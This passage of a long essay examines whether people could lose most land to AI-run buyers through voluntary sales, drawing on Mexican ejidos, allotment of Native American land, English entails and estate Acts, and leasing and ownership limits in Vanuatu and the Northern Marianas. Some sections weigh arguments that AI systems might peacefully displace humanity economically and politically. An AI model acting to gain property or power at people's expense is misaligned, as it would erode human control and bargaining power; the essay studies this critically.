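Other counts also show a small change. The Mexican forestry organisation CCMSS (2023) gives a total of 103.3 million hectares in 1991, 105.9 million in 2007 and 99.5 million in 2018. The last figure comes from a land registry and the others from censuses, so different methods may explain part of the change. CCMSS also found that ejido members converted 1.2 million hectares of individual plots to full private title between 2010 and 2021. Such plots covered 30.8 million hectares in 2015 (Plassot, 2017), so members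 were converting about a third of 1 per cent of this land a year. A member who converts a plot may still keep it.

One explanation is that people did not want to sell. According to *Procede a failed programme to reduce poverty and inequalities in Mexico*, peasants, especially indigenous people, rejected individual title because they thought losing collective property would weaken them. Full title also had fewer advantages than reformers expected. Members already had certificates for their plots, and as Castaneda Dower and Pfutze note, informal land markets existed inside ejidos before the reform. A farmer could sell to a neighbour without going through the assembly. An owner with full title would also often have to pay property tax.

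The official figures also miss some of the loss from these informal sales, because land may still count as ejido land after the people who used it have lost control of it. In Sinaloa, a major farming state, only 5 per cent of the individual plots have become private property, but de Ita reports that outsiders buy rights from the original members by pretending to settle in the ejido. In Yucatán, insiders have worked with lawyers and businessmen to reclassify communal forest as individual plots or building land, and have apparently sold tens of thousands of hectares.

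The reform is also a weak test of very high offers. Land near a growing city or a beach resort can sell for very high prices, but much ejido land is forest, dry pasture or small plots far from buyers who would pay that much. Nobody has offered ejido members across Mexico ten times the farm value of their land. The low rate of sale is good evidence that people given the right to sell do not all rush to use it, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if AI demand raised prices nearly everywhere.

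### What made the difference

| Land | Who had to agree | Common pressures on owners | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reservations, 1887–1934 | The individual owner for allotments, and often only the government for surplus land | Tax, debt, forced patents | 2.2% |
| Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1910 | Individual owners, except where the Crown confiscated land | Court and survey costs, debt | 2.2% |
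| Mexican ejidos, 2010–2021 | The assembly, then the individual member | Local debts, informal buyers | 0.1% |

The annual loss is the share of the remaining land lost each year. For Mexico, it counts only plots converted to full title, as a share of all ejido and community land. The American and New Zealand figures include land that governments took, so they do not measure willing sales alone, but they show how quickly a people can lose most of its land. At 2.2 per cent a year, half is gone in 31 years.

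Group consent is the most obvious difference between Mexico and the other two countries. A poor or indebted member of an ejido can't convert a plot until most of the assembly agrees, and even then can't convert the shared land. But collective ownership alone did little to protect Native Americans' land. NADP found that 47 reservations the government had not divided by 1904 had still lost more than 37 per cent of their land since 1887, or about 2.7 per cent a year. Tribes held that land in common, but the government could override them. Group consent seems to slow sales only where the state treats a refusal as final.

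The need for cash also mattered, because land that fed a family but earned little money became dangerous to own once it brought a yearly tax bill or a survey debt. The family on the acre could face the same danger if an AI boom raised its tax bill. Restrictions on sale protected some American land from tax and creditors, but they also made it harder to borrow against and left it less developed, as Dippel and colleagues found.

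American and New Zealand buyers often acquired huge areas for very little money, partly because they understood the law better than the sellers did. They knew when a tax sale was coming, which heirs had inherited a plot and how to get a judge to divide a block. AI systems could provide that kind of knowledge very cheaply to any company that wants land. AI could also give sellers good legal advice, which few Native American or Māori owners had. A family with competent advice and no debts would be much harder to exploit.

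The sellers would also have more political power, at least at first. Settlers could vote for the officials who handled the land sales, while many Native Americans were not US citizens until 1924. People selling to AI companies would initially elect the governments that write property law, so they could tax the buyers or forbid further sales. They might not want to, since each seller would expect a large payment and the state could collect part of it. In the American and New Zealand cases, most of the gain went to people other than the sellers, so there is reason to expect less resistance from sellers who get a good price.

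### How much land came back

American tribes have regained little of what they lost. In 1934 Congress ended allotment and extended the trust on remaining allotments indefinitely. The next year, a federal board recommended that the government spend $103 million to buy 25 million acres for Native Americans. White ranchers objected, and Congress approved $5 million.

nativeland.info quotes the National Congress of American Indians, which says that only about 8 per cent of the lost 90 million acres has returned to trust ownership since 1934. Over more than eighty years, that is about 0.1 per cent a year. The site also says that the government now holds 66 million acres in trust, 18 million more than the usual figure for 1934. If the two totals cover the same kinds of land, the rate was closer to 0.3 per cent.

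If people sold 1 per cent of their land each year, as in the earlier table, even the higher of these return rates would leave them with only 23 per cent of the land in the long run. AI buyers might return land even more slowly, because tribes often bought from farming families, whose members retire, die and divide their estates.

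## If every sale is voluntary, is anyone wronged?

A sale to an AI company probably does no wrong to an owner who understands the deal and could comfortably refuse it. Other people may still have a complaint, especially tenants, neighbours and later generations, who are left somewhat worse off without having agreed to the sale. Many Native American and Māori sellers had debts, bad advice or no real choice, so their losses are easy to condemn. It is much harder to say what is wrong with an honest sale at an excellent price.

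### The case for letting people sell

The family on the acre can sell it for $1 million, buy similar ground far from any power line, and keep nearly all of the money. Anyone who calls the sale a loss has to explain why the family's own judgement of its garden's worth isn't decisive.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this argument a general form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his view, people justly hold whatever they fairly took from nature or got by gift or exchange from someone who justly held it. "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," he wrote. His best-known example begins with any distribution of wealth the reader thinks fair. A million basketball fans then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Nozick argued that nobody can complain, because the fans chose to pay and everyone else still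 has what they had. A government that wanted the old distribution back would have to keep stopping people from spending their own money as they liked.

The same reasoning seems to apply to land. A rule that people must always own half of the Earth requires the kind of fixed pattern that free exchange would upset.

Nozick's argument applies only to land that its owners justly hold, and much American farmland was taken from tribes. He accepted that past injustice calls for correction, but that would mean returning land to the people who lost it, which is no reason to stop the present owners from selling to AI companies in particular. His claim that everyone else still has what they had before is a bigger difficulty. When fans paid Chamberlain their quarters, other people's seats stayed the same, but a new data centre may make the farm beside it noisier, even though the farm's owner keeps the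 title.

Barnett goes further than Nozick and argues that people could lose most of their share of the world's wealth and power without anything bad happening. He distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people's share may become very small, but they stay safe and keep their legal rights. He excludes cases where AI systems steal people's wealth or heat the atmosphere until humans can't survive.

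Barnett compares AI systems to children, who grow up, pursue their own goals and eventually take over from their parents. He thinks sufficiently sophisticated AI systems should have the same freedom, whatever their minds run on. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how far they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. On that view, an acre of land could do more good holding servers than growing vegetables, if the AI systems using the servers had preferences that counted.

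It is uncertain whether AI systems would be conscious. Barnett reasons that consciousness seems widespread among animals, so it probably serves some function and might also arise in machines that behave in similar ways. This argument is suggestive at best. He also grants that governments should be cautious, because people have long experience of how children turn out and very little experience with advanced AI. Even if AI systems deserve some land, it doesn't follow that today's tenants should be the ones to make room for them.

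Barnett expects people in this world to live like retirees, who can be comfortable without working because they have savings, investments and state support. He says the law would protect them, just as it now protects each person from the rest of society, which could easily overpower any individual. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this: they expect gradual progress in AI to weaken voting and consumer choice too. Pensions are safe partly because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. AI systems would not share the younger voters' motive, since they would not expect to become human.

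### Would the sellers stay rich?

Retirees also need savings that keep up with the cost of living. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that people would lose control of a fast-growing AI economy even if they owned all its capital at the start. Most growth would come from new industries, and the newcomers who built them would keep part of the gains. Existing owners couldn't protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because nobody can invest in every start-up. Shareholders also struggle to control managers who know the business better than they do, and would struggle more if the managers were AI systems.

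Owners would lose some of the gain by setting their prices without knowing what the land is worth to the buyer. Millidge points out that an industrialist knew how productive a factory would be on a given site, while the landowner knew only about farming. A family selling to an AI company has the same problem. If the family accepts $100,000 for an acre that is worth $1 million to the company, it has willingly given up most of the gain.

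Millidge illustrates the result with an example in which newcomers capture 1 per cent of the value in each round of growth. The original owners' share then shrinks by 1 per cent each round and halves in 69 rounds, as it did with yearly land sales in the earlier section. He thinks newcomers actually capture much more, since established owners probably capture less than half of new value. If newcomers captured 50 per cent each round, the original owners would have less than 1 per cent of the economy after seven rounds.

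A shrinking share does not have to make anyone poorer. If the original owners lose a fraction λ of their share each round (the leak) and the economy grows by a factor G, their wealth is multiplied by G · (1 − λ) each round. With a 1 per cent leak and an economy that doubles each round, they have about 119 times their starting wealth after seven rounds. With a 50 per cent leak and the same growth, their wealth stays the same.

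In the second case, they may not be able to buy back what they sold. The economy is then 128 times as large. Renting an acre costs 128 times as much if rents rise in step with output, or 11 times as much if the elasticity is 2 and technology stays the same. Former landowners could have cheap robots and excellent medicine but be unable to afford a garden.

Millidge's argument also works only if the newcomers are AI systems that keep their gains. If AI systems loyally served human owners, the gains could go to other people, and the family might lose its place to a luckier neighbour without humanity losing anything. One critic of Barnett's view asked how independent AI systems would get rich, since competition among copies could push their wages down to the cost of running them. Whether humanity loses out therefore depends partly on whether the law lets AI systems own property.

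Duvenaud and Millidge both compare humanity to the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance over one or two centuries of industrialisation. Accounts differ on how individual aristocrats fared. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Barnett thinks many prospered, either by investing in industry or because the country grew richer around them. None of the three gives figures.

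English history gives some support to both sides. Farm rents fell for about two decades after cheap American grain began to arrive in the 1870s, and many estates later broke up. But the Grosvenor family, which let much of Mayfair and Belgravia on long leases, is still among the richest in Britain, and the aristocracy and gentry still own a large part of England. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that landowners would become poor, particularly since the danger here comes from rising rents, but better evidence that they would stop running the country.

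Millidge thinks almost everyone could live in far greater abundance than today while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and that people's political power would outlast their economic power. If he is right, most sellers would have little to complain about on their own behalf.

### People who agreed to nothing

In Mason County, the mobile-home tenants have to leave even though they sold nothing, and the owners who refused to sell will probably live beside a data centre anyway. Children may inherit money instead of a farm, or nothing if their parents spend it.

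Not every such loss is a wrong. If a company outbids a young farmer for a field, the farmer loses his chance to buy it, as any losing bidder does. Economists distinguish losses that people suffer only through prices from direct harms such as noise. When rents rise, the landlord gains what the tenant loses, so society as a whole is no poorer, whereas the sleep a neighbour loses to a noisy generator is not transferred to anyone else.

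That distinction helps us judge whether a sale is efficient but does little for the tenant. An extra $500 a month in rent counts as a transfer, but it can still leave a family homeless. A government could allow the sale and tax the seller's gain to rehouse the tenants.

Later generations are harder to compensate because they are not there to bargain. Parents normally have the right to sell the farm, and children have no general right to inherit it. But a child whose parents sell can usually buy land from somebody else, which won't be possible if most parents sell to AI companies that never resell.

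The economist John Hartwick showed in 1977 that a society using up a mineral can keep its consumption steady by investing all the rent it earns from the mineral, provided that machines can replace the mineral well enough. Land sellers who invested the whole price might similarly keep their heirs' consumption steady. But money can replace a wheat field more easily than a place to live, and sellers don't have to invest it.

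### One hundred owners

Sales can leave every owner worse off even when each owner gains by selling. Suppose there are 100 owners, and each sale makes the seller 10 better off and every other owner 0.2 worse off, perhaps because a school loses pupils or a river becomes harder to protect. Each owner is better off selling, whatever the others do. But if they all sell, each gains 10 from their own sale and loses 99 × 0.2, or 19.8, from the others' sales, so each ends up 9.8 worse off than if nobody had sold.

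No owner has made a mistake, and every contract was legally fair. Still, all 100 owners would vote for a law that stopped them all from selling.

This result depends on sellers continuing to suffer from later sales. If selling meant moving away and escaping all further harm, the first seller would gain 10 and the last would lose 9.8. The owners would gain 10 in total, or 0.1 each on average, and each would have a reason to sell before the neighbours did. The worse result, in which sellers keep suffering, fits the sale of most of the Earth better, because people can't move away from that loss as they often can from a data centre's noise.

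| What happens | Change for each owner |
|---|---|
| Nobody sells | 0 |
| All sell and stay exposed to the harm | −9.8 |
| All sell, and each escapes harm from later sales | From +10 for the first seller to −9.8 for the last |
| All sell, and buyers pay for the harm | +10 |

The size of the harm matters too. If each sale harmed the others by 0.1 instead of 0.2, everybody would end up 0.1 better off by selling. Nobody has measured this harm for land sales to AI companies, so the example shows only that unanimous consent can produce a bad outcome.

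The owners could solve the problem by agreeing that none of them will sell. They could also pay a would-be seller to stay. The other 99 lose 19.8 between them when he sells, so they would be better off paying him the 10 he would have gained, or about 0.1 each. But each would like the others to pay. Ninety-six families in Salem Township did act together, but they were organising a sale that all of them wanted. An agreement among hundreds of millions of landowners would need a government.

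Buyers could instead pay the other owners 19.8 in compensation on each sale. If a buyer would have gained less than 9.8, the sale is no longer worthwhile, even if the seller gives up his whole gain of 10 to save it. If the buyer gains much more, it pays, and every owner can end up 10 better off.

Compensation removes the owners' complaint, but it would not keep much land under human ownership. The more AI companies could earn from land, the more easily they could pay for the harm and still buy the land.

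### When should the law forbid a sale?

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect a right such as ownership. Under a property rule, the company has to offer the family a price it accepts. Under a liability rule, the company can take the acre without the family's agreement by paying a price that a court or official sets. If the acre is inalienable, the family can't sell it even if both sides want the sale. All three rules can protect the same house. Its owner can refuse a private buyer, but he can't refuse a government that pays compensation, and he can't make a valid sale while drunk.

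To show when a ban on sale makes sense, Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours would lose more than he gains, but there are too many of them to bargain with him. The state could tax each such sale by the amount of harm it would cause. If the tax would clearly be more than any polluter would pay, a ban gives the same result without anyone having to calculate the tax.

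That shortcut may not work for AI companies, which could be rich enough to pay the tax. A ban would then need a different justification, and Calabresi and Melamed offer several. Some harms have no acceptable price, such as the distress people feel when others sell themselves into slavery. People may also want to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Owners who expect to give in to a million-dollar offer might vote for a ban today. Full paternalism, where others decide what is best for the seller, is harder to defend when the seller is a well-advised adult.

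Calabresi and Melamed also warn that a ban always makes somebody richer, whatever its stated purpose. Forbidding sales to AI companies would cost the family $980,000 and keep land cheap for farmers who want to expand. Those farmers might support the ban even if they cared little about the future of humanity.

Susan Rose-Ackerman, in *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985), treats restrictions on sale largely as a second-best tool, useful when a more direct way of preventing harm to others costs too much. She also divides inalienability into limits on who may own a thing, what the owner must do with it, and whether he may sell it or only give it away. American homestead laws, for example, gave settlers public land on condition that they lived on it and farmed it. A similar law today could let the family sell to anyone who would live on the acre. This would protect human use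 of the land and restrict the family's freedom less than a complete ban, although the family would have to turn down the highest offer.

In *Why Restrain Alienation?* (1985), Richard Epstein treats the right to sell as a normal part of ownership, so anyone who wants to restrict it must justify doing so. He accepts restrictions that prevent harm to outsiders, such as limits on riverside owners selling their water rights when the sales would drain a river that others share. Otherwise he would leave owners free to sell.

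Epstein's approach raises a difficulty for any ban aimed at AI buyers. A company run by people could use land in ways that cause the same noise, pollution and heavy water use, and governments can regulate those harms directly. A ban on sale makes sense only if some harm depends on who owns the land. The best candidate is probably the permanent loss of human bargaining power, if AI buyers rarely resell. That loss could be very serious, but no single sale causes a noticeable part of it.

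Other reasons for a ban concern the seller's own life. In *Market-Inalienability*, Radin (1987) distinguishes personal property, which has become part of who somebody is, from fungible property, which money can replace. In earlier work, Radin compared a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller with one stolen from its wearer. Insurance can cover the jeweller's loss, but perhaps no amount of money would make up for the wearer's.

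A strong attachment makes property personal in Radin's sense only if it is part of a good human life. She thinks people's attachment to their homes meets this condition, but a robber baron's attachment to an empire he holds for power does not. So her theory might protect the family's house and garden, but it would do little to protect the pension fund's wheat fields or the owner's back 99 acres, and land of that kind covers far more of the Earth.

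Even for homes, the theory doesn't necessarily justify a ban. One argument for forbidding sales is that once some people sell a thing, everyone begins to think of it in terms of money. Radin doubts that this always happens, since many people value their homes in other ways even though homes have a market price. She also describes a "double bind", in which a ban may stop poor people from selling the one thing that would pay for food or medical care, while most of the benefit goes to people who are already comfortable. She therefore suggests partial limits, which allow a sale but restrict the market around it.

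Her later *From Babyselling to Boilerplate* considers the view that some sales are wrong because they are "desperate exchanges". A family that sells because it can't pay its property tax fits that description. Forbidding the sale would leave the family with the tax bill, while cutting the tax would let it choose whether to sell.

### Enough, and as good

John Locke set out an older limit on property in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that a person who works on unowned land can make it his own, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". He was writing about the first person to take a piece of land, not about later sales. But if the condition applied only to that first taking, a company could buy the whole planet from people who had each met it.

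Even on Nozick's account, a chain of voluntary sales can end in injustice. He wrote that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water, and that owners have no right to sell their property into a combined holding that breaks Locke's condition.

His version of the limit is weak, though. It compares people's lives with the very poor ones they would have had if nobody could own anything privately. A landless person with a comfortable income from the AI economy would therefore have no claim, though someone who couldn't buy bread because solar panels covered the fields probably would.

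Locke made a similar comparison when he wrote that a king in America, with a large and fertile territory, was worse fed, housed and clothed than a day labourer in England. He also argued that someone who gets as much from ten farmed acres as from a hundred wild ones has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. Settlers used such arguments to justify taking Native American land. An AI company could make the same argument about the family's garden, which earns a fiftieth of what servers would.

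A stricter reading of Locke would require land itself to be left for others, not only money. If that meant one acre for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, it would take a little over a fifth of the Earth's land. Owners could sell nearly four fifths of it before the limit applied, and then the remaining owners would have to stop. This would be hard on them, because they would lose their chance at a large payment only because others had sold first.

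### Who rules the owner?

Any limit on sale gives someone else power over the living owner, whether that is a dead ancestor, as with an entail, or the majority, as with a law. Suppose 98 of the 100 owners vote for a ban and the other two need money for medical treatment. The ban saves the group from a bad outcome, but those two may bear most of the burden.

The majority could compensate owners who are stopped from selling. In the example, stopping one sale saves the others 19.8 and costs the owner 10, so they could pay him 10 and still be 9.8 better off. Governments and charities already do something like this when they buy conservation easements. But once AI companies offer $1 million an acre for farmland worth $20,000, full compensation would cost about $980,000 an acre, and few governments could afford to pay that for much of their territory.

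The complaint about the dead applies to selling as well. People born a century from now will have had no say in either a ban passed today or today's sales. A later legislature can repeal a ban, but it can't easily recover land from an AI company without buying it at the market price or taking it by force.

Duvenaud says in the interview with Wiblin that if people keep control, they can still hand the future to other kinds of minds later, if they come to think that best. This is a good reason to go slowly while so much about AI is uncertain, even for someone who accepts Barnett's argument. It is a stronger reason for a limit that later generations can lift than for a permanent one.

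## Can the law make land impossible to sell?

A legislature can forbid owners to sell land, but the ban is hard to keep in force once buyers offer far more than the land earns in its permitted use. For six centuries, English families used legal restrictions to keep their estates from being sold, while courts and Parliament kept giving them ways to sell. Some island governments instead restrict who may buy land, and their rules have lasted for decades. But an outsider who can't buy may still be able to take a very long lease, and no American law yet stops an AI-run company from buying land.

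### The entail and the sham lawsuit

A medieval English landowner who wanted a farm to stay in the family could give it to his son "and the heirs of his body", meaning the son's descendants. Judges treated this as a gift conditional on the son having a child. Once he had one, he could sell the farm to anyone, leaving the child nothing.

In 1285 Parliament passed the statute De Donis Conditionalibus ("on conditional gifts"), which required courts to follow the giver's wishes. If the son sold the farm, his heir could recover it from the buyer after the son's death. If the family line died out, the farm went back to the giver or the giver's heirs. Lawyers called this form of ownership an entail. The holder could sell only his right to use the farm until he died, and few people would pay much for that.

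In the fifteenth century, lawyers developed the common recovery, a sham lawsuit that turned an entail into ordinary ownership. Suppose Adam holds an entailed farm and wants to sell it to Ben.

1. Ben sues Adam, falsely claiming that the farm already belongs to him.
2. Adam answers that he got the farm from Charles, who guaranteed the title. Charles is usually a minor court official who owns no land and plays this part for a small fee.
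3. Charles admits that he gave the guarantee, leaves the courtroom and does not come back, so he loses by default.
4. The judge awards the farm to Ben and orders Charles to give Adam another farm of equal value.

On paper, Adam's heirs lose nothing because they will inherit the second farm under the same entail, but Charles has no farm to give. Ben now owns the first farm outright and pays Adam the agreed price.

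The judges knew the claim was false and accepted it anyway. Recoveries became so routine that in 1833 Parliament replaced them with a simple deed. Adam, Ben and Charles all wanted the same result, and the people who stood to lose, Adam's descendants, were often children or not yet born. A ban on selling to AI companies would have the same weakness if only the buyer and the seller could take part in the case.

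### Renewing the restriction every generation

In the seventeenth century, lawyers devised a restriction that one owner could not break alone. Under a strict settlement, the living heir became a life tenant, who could use the land and collect its income until he died. The entail went to his eldest son, who usually had not been born yet. Breaking the entail by a recovery required its holder to take part, so the life tenant had to wait until that son was 21 and then persuade him to agree.

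When that day came, most families made a new settlement instead of selling. The son often wanted money, especially if he was about to marry, and his father could offer him an income at once. In return, the son agreed to become the next life tenant and the entail passed to his unborn son, so each generation gave up the right to sell shortly after acquiring it.

*Making property productive* (Bogart and Richardson, 2009) cites estimates that between a quarter and three quarters of England was under strict settlement when the practice was at its peak. Under most early settlements, the life tenant could not sell or mortgage the land, or grant a lease that would outlast him. He could be liable for damages if he cut down trees or opened a mine. One man who inherited in 1762, at the age of 11, was still bound by the settlement in 1829. In those 67 years nobody had cut any timber, and nearly all the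 old trees had rotted.

Buyers also took a risk, because settlements were private documents. Bogart and Richardson describe a man who bought land, built a good house on it and lived there for 40 years. The seller's daughter then found her parents' marriage settlement, which did not permit the sale. She sued and recovered the estate, so the buyer lost the land, the house and his money. A restriction on selling land is much more effective when someone outside the sale has a reason and a right to challenge the sale.

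### Paying Parliament for permission

A family that could not wait for an heir to turn 21 could ask Parliament for a private Act, known as an estate Act. Parliament passed about 3,500 of them between 1660 and 1830, of which 1,814 authorised sales, 538 leases and 273 exchanges of land. Sale Acts became much more common in the 1690s and averaged 11 a year in the eighteenth century, according to *Estate Acts, 1600 to 1830* (Bogart and Richardson, 2008). Lease Acts averaged about three a year from 1715 to 1790 and six a year over the next four decades, peaking at 25 in 1825.

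The procedure protected relatives better than a common recovery did, because the family had to notify everyone with a claim on the land, and those people could object before a committee. An Act still usually took only weeks. One bill in 1831 cost £534 in all, while an 1808 case in Chancery, the court that enforced settlements, cost more than £3,700 and ran for over 16 years before the barristers received their instructions.

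A roughly fixed cost like this protects cheap land much better than valuable land, because the more a buyer will pay, the more the holder gains by undoing the restriction. Suppose a life tenant has ten acres that a farmer would buy for £50 an acre. If a builder offers £60, the extra £100 does not justify spending £534 on an Act. If the town grows and the builder offers £200 an acre, the gain is £1,500. For the family on the acre, the gain is $980,000, which would pay for a great deal of legal work.

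The pattern of estate Acts fits this prediction. Bogart and Richardson compared English counties between 1760 and 1830 and found a correlation of 0.82 (the maximum is 1) between population growth and the number of Acts authorising sales and leases. Middlesex, where London was expanding, had more than 20 sale Acts per 100 square miles, while the next-highest group included counties with as few as three. In 1724 the Duke of Norfolk obtained an Act allowing leases of up to 60 years, and the next year he registered a 42-year building lease in London, during a property boom there.

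The correlation probably exaggerates the effect because it uses county totals, and a large, populous county is likely to score high on both measures. It also can't show whether growing towns led families to seek Acts or the Acts helped towns grow. Bogart and Richardson think both happened.

Changes over time give a better test. A fall in the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) makes building cheaper to finance and raises the present value of future rents. *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain* (Bogart and Richardson, 2010) found that a fall of one percentage point was followed by about half an extra sale or lease Act over the next two years. It found no such link for private Acts about marriages, naturalisation and official posts, which went through the same procedure, so the extra Acts probably weren't just a result of Parliament being busier when interest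 rates fell. The effect is small, though, since Parliament was passing well over ten sale and lease Acts a year.

These counts don't show how many acres families sold. Landowners could also allow sales without an Act by putting a power of sale into a new settlement, which became more common in the nineteenth century. Access to Acts may have been unequal too. *To destroy the settlement of estate* (2019), a study of 65 randomly chosen Acts from 1660 to 1702, found that most were for members of Parliament and their families.

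Parliament often made the seller buy other land of equal value and settle it on the same terms, a condition that became more common during the eighteenth century. It protects a family's position but not the human preserve as a whole. If the family on the acre sells to an AI company and buys a field from a neighbour, the family has as much land as before, but people together have one acre less.

### Keeping the money in the family

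By the middle of the nineteenth century, Parliament was loosening settlements by general law. legalblog.ie's *Property Law Reform I* describes Acts of 1856 and 1877 that let courts approve sales of settled estates, and an 1864 Act that let life tenants raise money for drainage, fences, roads and other improvements. The Settled Land Act 1882 then gave life tenants the power to sell without asking a court or Parliament, and a settlement could not take that power away. However, selling the main family house required the trustees' consent or a court order.

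The Act separated the family's wealth from its land. A buyer paid the trustees or the court, never the life tenant. The trustees invested the money in securities or other land, the life tenant received the income, and the next heir took over when he died. If an estate sold for £50,000 and the investments earned 3 per cent, the life tenant got £1,500 a year but could not spend the £50,000. The buyer got the land free of the family's claims, which now applied to the money.

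This was fair to heirs, but it also removed the main argument for keeping land unsaleable, since they no longer lost their inheritance when the land was sold. A modern legislature under pressure from AI buyers could do the same by letting the owner of every restricted farm sell, on condition that the proceeds stay in trust for the owner's descendants. The sale might make the descendants much richer, but the AI company would still own the land.

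England has since gone further, and nobody has been able to create a new entail or strict settlement there since 1997.

Repeal may be a greater danger to a modern ban than lawyers who find ways around it. If a law prevents the sale of 100,000 acres in one county, and each acre would fetch $980,000 more without it, the owners could gain up to $98 billion from repeal, though less if selling so much land at once lowered prices. The owners can also vote, and a company that wants the land can pay for their campaign.

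### What unsaleable land costs

A ban on selling land has a downside even if it holds. The end of allotment in 1934 made that downside measurable, because some plots had already passed into ordinary fee-simple ownership, while others stayed in federal trust and could not be freely sold by their holders.

Dippel and colleagues used satellite images from 1974 onwards to compare trust plots with neighbouring fee-simple plots. Neighbouring plots tend to have similar soil, climate and access to towns, so a difference in development is more likely to come from the form of ownership. The researchers found that the fee-simple plots were 13 per cent more likely to be developed, decades after the government had fixed the titles.

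A trust plot is hard to use as security for a loan, so its holder may be unable to borrow for a house or an irrigation system. Shared inheritance adds to the difficulty because, as *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2019) explains, the original holder's descendants must agree almost unanimously before they can sell a plot or change its use. If each owner has three heirs, a 160-acre plot has 81 owners after four generations, and an equal share is about two acres. If all 81 must agree to a new barn and each is 95 per cent likely to say yes, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is less than 2 per cent.

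So some of the measured gap comes from having many owners rather than from the limit on sale. VoxEU describes a similar deadlock in the rural American South, where a 1980 estimate found that half of all Black-owned land was held in shared inheritances. No federal trust stopped those owners from selling. A ban that let one heir take over each farm might cost less.

There are other reasons for caution. Officials did not choose at random which plots became fee simple, and neighbouring plots can differ in ways satellite images don't show. Many fee-simple plots also passed to outsiders, who may have had more money to invest. And some owners may want their plots to have no buildings. But a ban meant to protect human use of the land does that poorly if the people who live there can't get a loan to build a house.

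The cost would be much larger in an AI boom. The family would give up about $49,000 a year in rent by keeping its acre as a farm instead of letting the company use it. It could gain roughly that much each year by getting around the ban without transferring the title.

### Leasing land that nobody can sell

Vanuatu, an island country in the South Pacific, forbids the sale of custom land but allows owners to lease it. Outsiders had taken much of the country's land over decades, and the 1980 constitution gave land back to what the Pacific Data Hub calls "indigenous custom owners and their descendants". Extended families now hold more than 80 per cent of the country's land and are supposed to decide together how to use it.

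A lease can run for up to 75 years, according to Vanuatu's Ministry of Lands. The tenant can also sub-lease or mortgage the land, as UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, explains in a guide to the country's land law. So a developer can lease a stretch of coast, divide it into plots and sell sub-leases to people who want a house by the sea, without buying any land.

By 2014, leases covered an estimated 56.5 per cent of the coast of Efate, the island with Vanuatu's capital, according to Global Issues' *Vanuatu Puts Indigenous Rights First in Land Reform* (2014). The World Bank's *Leasing in Vanuatu* (2010) found that leasing soon also became the way to acquire land that had always been under customary ownership.

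The first 75 years of rent make up 76 per cent of a plot's price at the ordinary rates in the earlier example of a 30-year lease, and more than 99.99 per cent at the boom's rates. During the boom, a company barred from buying the land can therefore pay almost as much for a 75-year lease as for the title, and the owners have almost as much reason to accept.

Group consent was a weaker safeguard in practice than in law. In a book about leases in north-west Efate between 2000 and 2014, the land researcher Siobhan McDonnell found that a few local men, whom she calls "masters of modernity", helped to arrange the deals (reviewed in Naupa and Waiwai, 2024, *The future of land management in Vanuatu*). People in the village of Mangaliliu went to court over a lease that, according to Inter Press Service, they had never agreed to. The World Bank (2012) warned that badly run leasing shut whole groups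 out of the decisions and the money, and was likely to cause more conflict.

A lease does at least end, unlike a sale. A 75-year lease signed in 2005 runs out in 2080, and the owners' grandchildren can then decide whether to lease the land again. In the earlier calculations, even a small yearly return of land made a great difference over three centuries. But the grandchildren may find it hard to refuse a new lease if they have never farmed the land and live on the rent, or if they must pay for the tenant's buildings to get the land back.

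If the government set a much lower limit, a company wouldn't build a data centre on land it might lose in five years. English tenants were reluctant to build for the same reason when their lease might end with the life tenant's death. A very short limit would work like a ban on building, with the same cost to owners and the same pressure for repeal.

### Limiting who may buy

Another approach lets owners sell, but only to certain people. The Northern Mariana Islands, a US commonwealth in the western Pacific, have such a rule in Article XII of their constitution. The islands' Supreme Court quotes it as restricting "permanent and long-term interests in real property" to people of Northern Marianas descent. An owner can still sell to an eligible neighbour and move away, though for less than a foreign hotel company might pay.

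The rule at first let outsiders lease private land for up to 40 years. Concepcion Wabol sued a tenant, Victorino Villacrusis, arguing that his lease was longer than that. The trial court cut the lease to 40 years, but an appeals court held that it had been void from the start. A company loses nothing by asking for 99 years if courts only shorten illegal leases, but it could lose both the lease and its building if they cancel them.

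Villacrusis then argued that a rule based on ancestry violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in *Wabol v. Villacrusis*, first decided in 1990 and amended in 1992. According to LexPlug's *Concepcion S. Wabol v. Victorino Villacrusis Case Brief*, the court reasoned that the guarantee does not bind an island territory of this kind where applying it would be "impractical and anomalous", given the islands' culture and history. An American state almost certainly could not copy a rule based on descent. A rule that excluded software would not raise the same objection, because software has no right to equal protection.

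Wabol's case also complicates the lesson from England, because when land becomes more valuable, its holder has more to gain by evading a restriction, but other people with a claim to the land also have more to gain by enforcing it. A buyer who knows somebody may sue in twenty years will offer less today, or not buy at all. The daughter who recovered her family's estate after 40 years had the same kind of power. A ban on AI purchases might last longer if neighbours or heirs could challenge a sale and receive the land if they won.

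Outsiders can also pay an eligible person to buy land for them. Diana Ferreira, who was of Northern Marianas descent, bought three parcels with money from people who were not, and agreed to lease the land to a partnership she had formed with them. The islands' court at first treated her backers as the real owners, which would have made the purchase illegal. It relied on a doctrine that can give property to whoever paid for it. In 1993 the federal appeals court called this use of the doctrine "untenable". One of the islands' judges took that to mean that a court can't create a trust for people whom Article XII forbids to own the land. This protects Ferreira's title, but also makes it harder to prove that a local buyer is a front.

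According to the CNMI Supreme Court, the rule was originally meant to protect islanders for 25 years while they adjusted to joining the United States. The rule stayed in force after that period ended in 2011. A 1985 amendment had already relaxed it by raising the limit on leases to 55 years, but also tightened the test for companies, which can own land only if all their directors and voting shareholders are of Northern Marianas descent.

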